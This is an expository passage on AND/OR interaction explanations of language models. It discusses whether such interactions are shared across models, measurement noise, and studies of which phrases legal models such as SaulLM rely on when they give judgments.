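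To explain a model with both AND and OR interactions, a program splits each model output into an AND part and an OR part. Any split reproduces the outputs exactly, so the program searches for the one with the smallest sum of absolute interaction values. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) gives this rule for choosing the split.

The rule doesn't always have a single answer. In the "bad, awful" example from the first section, each word scores −2 alone and the two score −3 together. Two different descriptions fit these outputs equally well:

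| | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| bad | −1 | 0 |
| awful | −1 | 0 |
| bad OR awful | −1 | −2 |
| bad AND awful | 0 | −1 |
| Total of absolute values | 3 | 3 |

The words have no AND interaction in description A, a negative one in description B, and one of +1 in a description that allows only AND interactions. All three descriptions match every output, so the sign of an individual interaction can depend on the fitting procedure.

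### Interactions in different language models

If interactions depended mainly on noise or on the fitting procedure, independently trained models should share few of them. Lou and colleagues tested this on next-token prediction rather than text classification, using open models from several families, including Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma and BERT. They chose ten words at random from each prompt, measured the interactions among them, and counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in two models with the same sign.

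Depending on the model, 2 to 22 interactions were shared and 58 to 78 were not. The shared interactions tended to be stronger and of lower order. The unshared ones were often of higher order, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled out.

Ten words have about 2,000 possible AND and OR interactions. If two models each had 80 of them at random, they would share about three, and one or two of those would have the same sign. Chance could therefore explain two shared interactions but not 22. Part of the overlap may still be trivial, because single words count as interactions of order one. Two models that respond to the same words would share several interactions even if they combined the words differently.

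Lou and colleagues also calculated how much of the prediction comes from shared interactions:

share = |sum of shared effects| / (|sum of shared effects| + |sum of unshared effects|)

Among the more advanced models, this share was between 61% and 77%. It describes where the net score comes from, not how much of the model's activity is shared, because positive and negative effects cancel before the formula takes absolute values. For example, if the shared effects add up to 3 and the unshared effects are +10 and −9, the share is 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%, although the unshared effects are much larger before they cancel.

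Researchers often describe interactions as noise when they involve many words, differ between models and cancel each other out. Some of this noise could come from the measurement. An interaction among k words combines 2ᵏ outputs. If each output contains an independent error of about 0.1, the error in the interaction is about 0.2 for two words and 0.8 for six. These errors are positive as often as negative and differ between models. Small random errors in the outputs would therefore produce the same pattern that Lou and colleagues observed.

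The same explanation could apply to the results of Qin and colleagues, who made trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the strongest interactions changed sign, more than doubled or shrank by more than half, even though the model's answer stayed the same. In one question, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model may really have combined the four words differently, or the larger interaction may be harder to measure.

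*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the pattern isn't only measurement error. The researchers tracked interactions while training language models further on specific tasks. Many high-order, cancelling interactions disappeared within roughly the first 1,000 steps. New ones appeared later, as the gap between the models' training and test errors widened. This gap is a standard sign of overfitting and doesn't depend on any interaction method.

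Agreement between models tests generality, not faithfulness. If a classifier has learned to associate one actor's name with negative reviews, a faithful explanation should include that association even if no other classifier shares it. Models trained on similar texts can also agree because they share a bias.

### Combinations in legal judgments

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* uses AND and OR interactions to check the reasoning behind LLMs' legal decisions. Two senior legal experts chose ten phrases from each case. A group of 16 experts and volunteers then marked each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases mostly described someone else's actions. An AND interaction counted as reliable if it contained at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The reliable part of an OR interaction was its share of relevant phrases.

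In one case, Andy bit Charlie, and then Bob hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM, a language model trained on legal texts, correctly gave "Assault" as the judgment on Andy. Its strongest interactions included these single phrases:

| Phrase | Effect on "Assault" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| slightly injured | +0.47 | relevant |
| bit | +0.33 | relevant |
| with a shovel | +0.93 | forbidden |
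| death | −1.04 | forbidden |

Measured by total strength, 41.5% of SaulLM's interactions in this case were reliable, compared with 44.5% for BAI-Law, a Chinese legal model. Across five legal datasets and four models, more than half of the interactions were unreliable, even though the models' judgments often looked correct.

The labels record what people think the model should use, so these percentages measure plausibility. They are evidence of bad reasoning only if the interactions are faithful, and the exact match can't prove that they are. Some of the labels are also debatable. The negative effect of "death" is not obviously a mistake, because a death normally suggests a more serious crime than assault. A model that correctly separates Andy's actions from Bob's might need combinations that include both, but the scoring rule would always count those as unreliable.

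Another case gives stronger evidence because the test replaced words instead of masking them, which left no gaps in the sentences. In the original text, two men robbed Andy, a judge, and SaulLM answered "Robbery". When the researchers changed "a judge" to "a volunteer", the answer became "Not mentioned". "A programmer" also changed the answer, while "a lawyer" and "a policeman" did not. The interaction of the occupation with "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when "a volunteer" replaced "a judge". The victim's occupation has no bearing on whether a robbery took place, but the changed answers show that it affected the model's output. They do not show that this three-part interaction was the cause. To test that, the researchers would also have to reword "a day's work" and "belongings", separately and together with the occupation.
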